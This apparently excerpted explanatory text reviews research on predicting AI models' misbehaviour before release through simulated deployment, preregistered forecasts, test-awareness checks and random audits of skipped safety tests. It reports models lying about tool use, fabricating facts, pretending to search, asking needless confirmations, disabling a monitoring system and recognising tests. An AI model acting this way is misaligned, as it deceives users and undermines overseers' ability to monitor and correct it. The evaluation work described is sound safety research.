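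Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and release. This is mostly because some categories of misbehaviour are much more common than others and tend to stay that way. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change. Both had a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

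The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted a large fall in the rate of this behavior, but the rate more than tripled. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, the nine with the largest errors were all too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

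On the registered test, the simulation did not beat the forecast that nothing would change. The researchers scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the real count of K cases in N turns:

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

A lower score is better. They add half a case to every count before turning it into a forecast, because a forecast of zero would get an infinite penalty if a single case appeared. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least as favourable to the simulation would occur 66% of the time (p = 0.66).

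Common behaviours affect this score most. Compared with the no-change forecast, the simulation lost 57 points per 100,000 turns on calculator hacking, where its forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, and about 100 points on fabricated facts, where it was wrong by a factor of only 2.5. It gained 97 points on lying about tools, and would have beaten the no-change forecast overall if fabricated facts had been left out. An evaluator who cares most about rare misbehaviour should choose a different scoring rule before seeing the results.

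Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on large changes, which matter more. It was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much, so an evaluator can't use the simulation for only those categories.

The researchers also registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of turns. They assumed that their search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. Misbehaviour at the threshold rate would be expected to appear about 20 times, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic. The strength of this evidence depends on the assumption, which is supported by a single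 retrospective case in which the search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the method as a complement to adversarial testing, not a replacement. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Measuring those requires the methods for estimating very rare events.

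### How firmly the researchers had fixed the forecasts

Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they filed new forecasts, which they used in the main analysis. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The new forecasts were therefore blind to the measured outcomes, but GPT-5.4 had been in public use for weeks, so the researchers could have learned something about its behaviour in other ways.

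The March forecasts did not clearly beat either baseline (p = 0.64 against no change, p = 0.13 against the adversarial prompts). After the update, the April forecasts clearly beat the adversarial prompts (p = 0.006) but still did not clearly beat the no-change baseline (p = 0.20).

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the baselines. One was in the calculation for the adversarial prompts, and the other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation, and correcting them changed the p-values to 0.66 and 0.047. Because the corrections came so late, the researchers say that nobody should treat the second result as confirmed, even though it is below the usual 0.05 threshold. Evaluators can avoid copying errors by registering a program that calculates the baseline from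 the original data.

Each registered forecast was a single number without a prediction interval, so there is no coverage to check.

### Separating two sources of error

A deployment forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different conversations from those used in the forecast, or because the simulation differs from the real service. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own deployment. Comparing the results with the original forecast shows the effect of the different conversations, while comparing them with the real rate shows the effect of the simulated environment.

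Suppose the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000 turns, the second simulation gives 15 and the real rate is 45. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 3, so the real rate is 4.5 times the forecast. If one error makes the forecast too low and the other makes it too high, they partly cancel.

In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of 8 in the calculator-hacking forecast. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves real users. They have since fixed this difference.

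Rates also varied a lot from week to week while the same model was in use. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during those periods. An evaluator should therefore also register when outcomes will be measured. Williams and colleagues registered a window from 7 to 21 days after release.

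A surrogate predictor's error can be split the same way. Suppose the developer forecasts from provisional benchmark scores averaging 80, for which its curve gives 38%. The finished model averages 83, for which the curve gives 45%, and then scores 55% on the range. The forecast was 17 points too low, 7 because of the provisional scores and 10 because of the curve. Waiting for the final benchmark scores would have removed only the 7 points.

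If the provisional average had been 86, the curve would have given 52.5% and the forecast would have looked almost perfect. The curve would still have been 10 points too low for this model, but the error in the provisional average would have offset most of that. An evaluator who records only the total error could then trust the curve too much at the next release.

OpenAI now reduces the effect of a flawed environment by simulating both the old and new models, then applying the relative change to the old model's real rate. If the simulation halves every rate, an old model's real rate of 20 appears as 10. A new model's simulated rate of 15 is then a 50% increase, so the forecast for real use is 30. This correction works only if the environment distorts both models' behaviour equally. OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5.6 Sol and predicted about the same amount of disallowed content as for GPT-5.5.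 It also checked the environment by simulating GPT-5.5's deployment, and found a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

### Whether the model notices the simulation

A forecast based on simulated conversations is less reliable if the model can tell that they aren't real. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read conversations and decide whether each came from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of traditional evaluations. It mostly recognised the evaluations by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

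GPT-5.2 also reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 27% of runs on a set of tests for scheming. A reply under the forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests that the rate was higher in real conversations than in simulated ones because tool errors and other surprises make a model suspect a test, and these were more common in real use than in simulations without simulated tools.

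Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files or contact other computers, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the evaluator wants to forecast. The researchers instead had another language model generate the tools' responses. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services.

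The researchers tested this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees' coding agents. They gave a judge model a real run and a simulated one from the same starting point and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra help, the judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. With all of the extra help, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had alternately improved the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the result may be somewhat specific to that pair. For later models, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, OpenAI reports rates of 42% for Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

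OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 54,218 simulated coding tasks. The company's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a reduction of 53%. If we treat the counts as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

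Excluding the tasks where either model wrote that it suspected a simulation gave nearly the same reduction, 57%. These written suspicions therefore don't explain the difference between the models, though Astra might still have recognised some simulations without writing it down.

### Forecasts by outsiders

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. For each of three GPT-5-series models, they replaced the last reply in 100,000 conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. The predictions from WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, which is slightly better than chance.

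Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although the difference could have been due to chance. An outsider could use forecasts this rough to decide which behaviours to investigate. The forecasts may be less accurate for other companies' models, since WildChat's users were all talking to ChatGPT.

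### How cancelled tests hide a predictor's mistakes

Williams and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". A developer that skips tests when forecasts are low will have gaps in its scorecard, because it never runs the tests that could have shown those forecasts to be wrong. After several years, it might have no false rule-outs on record only because it never checked for them.

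The results that remain can also mislead. Suppose ten versions of a model would all score 52% on a test with a danger threshold of 50%. The predictor gives five of them 36% and the other five 68%. The developer skips the test when the prediction is below 40%, so it tests only the five with high predictions and finds that each prediction was 16 points too high. The other five are false rule-outs, which the developer doesn't discover because it never tests them. If it corrected the predictor by subtracting 16 points, the five low predictions would fall to 20%, even further from the actual score of 52%.

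Running a random share of the skipped tests repairs this. Suppose the developer runs one of the five, chosen at random, and finds that the prediction was 16 points too low. Each skipped test had a one in five chance of selection, so this result stands for five tests. The estimated average error is then

(5 × 16 − 5 × 16) / 10 = 0

The predictor has no average bias, which is correct, and the developer has found a false rule-out. It should now test the other four.

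A random audit of skipped tests can still miss many dangerous scores. If 5 of 100 skipped tests would have shown a dangerous score, a random audit of 20 has a 68% chance of including at least one of them. If the audit finds none, there could still be as many as 12 among the 100, at 95% confidence.

The developer is more likely to find false rule-outs if it audits more of the predictions close to the threshold. For example, it could run half of the skipped tests in that group and a tenth of the others. To estimate the total, it would then count each false rule-out found in the first group as two and each one in the second as ten. Every skipped test needs some chance of selection, because otherwise a class of mistakes could go undetected. The developer should draw the sample after it has fixed the forecasts, so that nobody can take more care over the ones that will be checked. It should also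 run the audits before release, while it can still act on a bad result.

Acting on a forecast can also hide its errors. If a high forecast leads the developer to retrain the model, a low score afterwards doesn't mean that the forecast was wrong. The developer can still check the forecast by keeping the original checkpoint and running the test on it.

Audits work best when a developer skips many tests, as it might with intermediate versions of a model. A developer that releases four flagship models a year and audits one in five skipped tests would run fewer than one audit a year on its flagships, even if it skipped the test for every release. At that rate, collecting the 19 forecast errors needed for a 95% bound would take almost 24 years.
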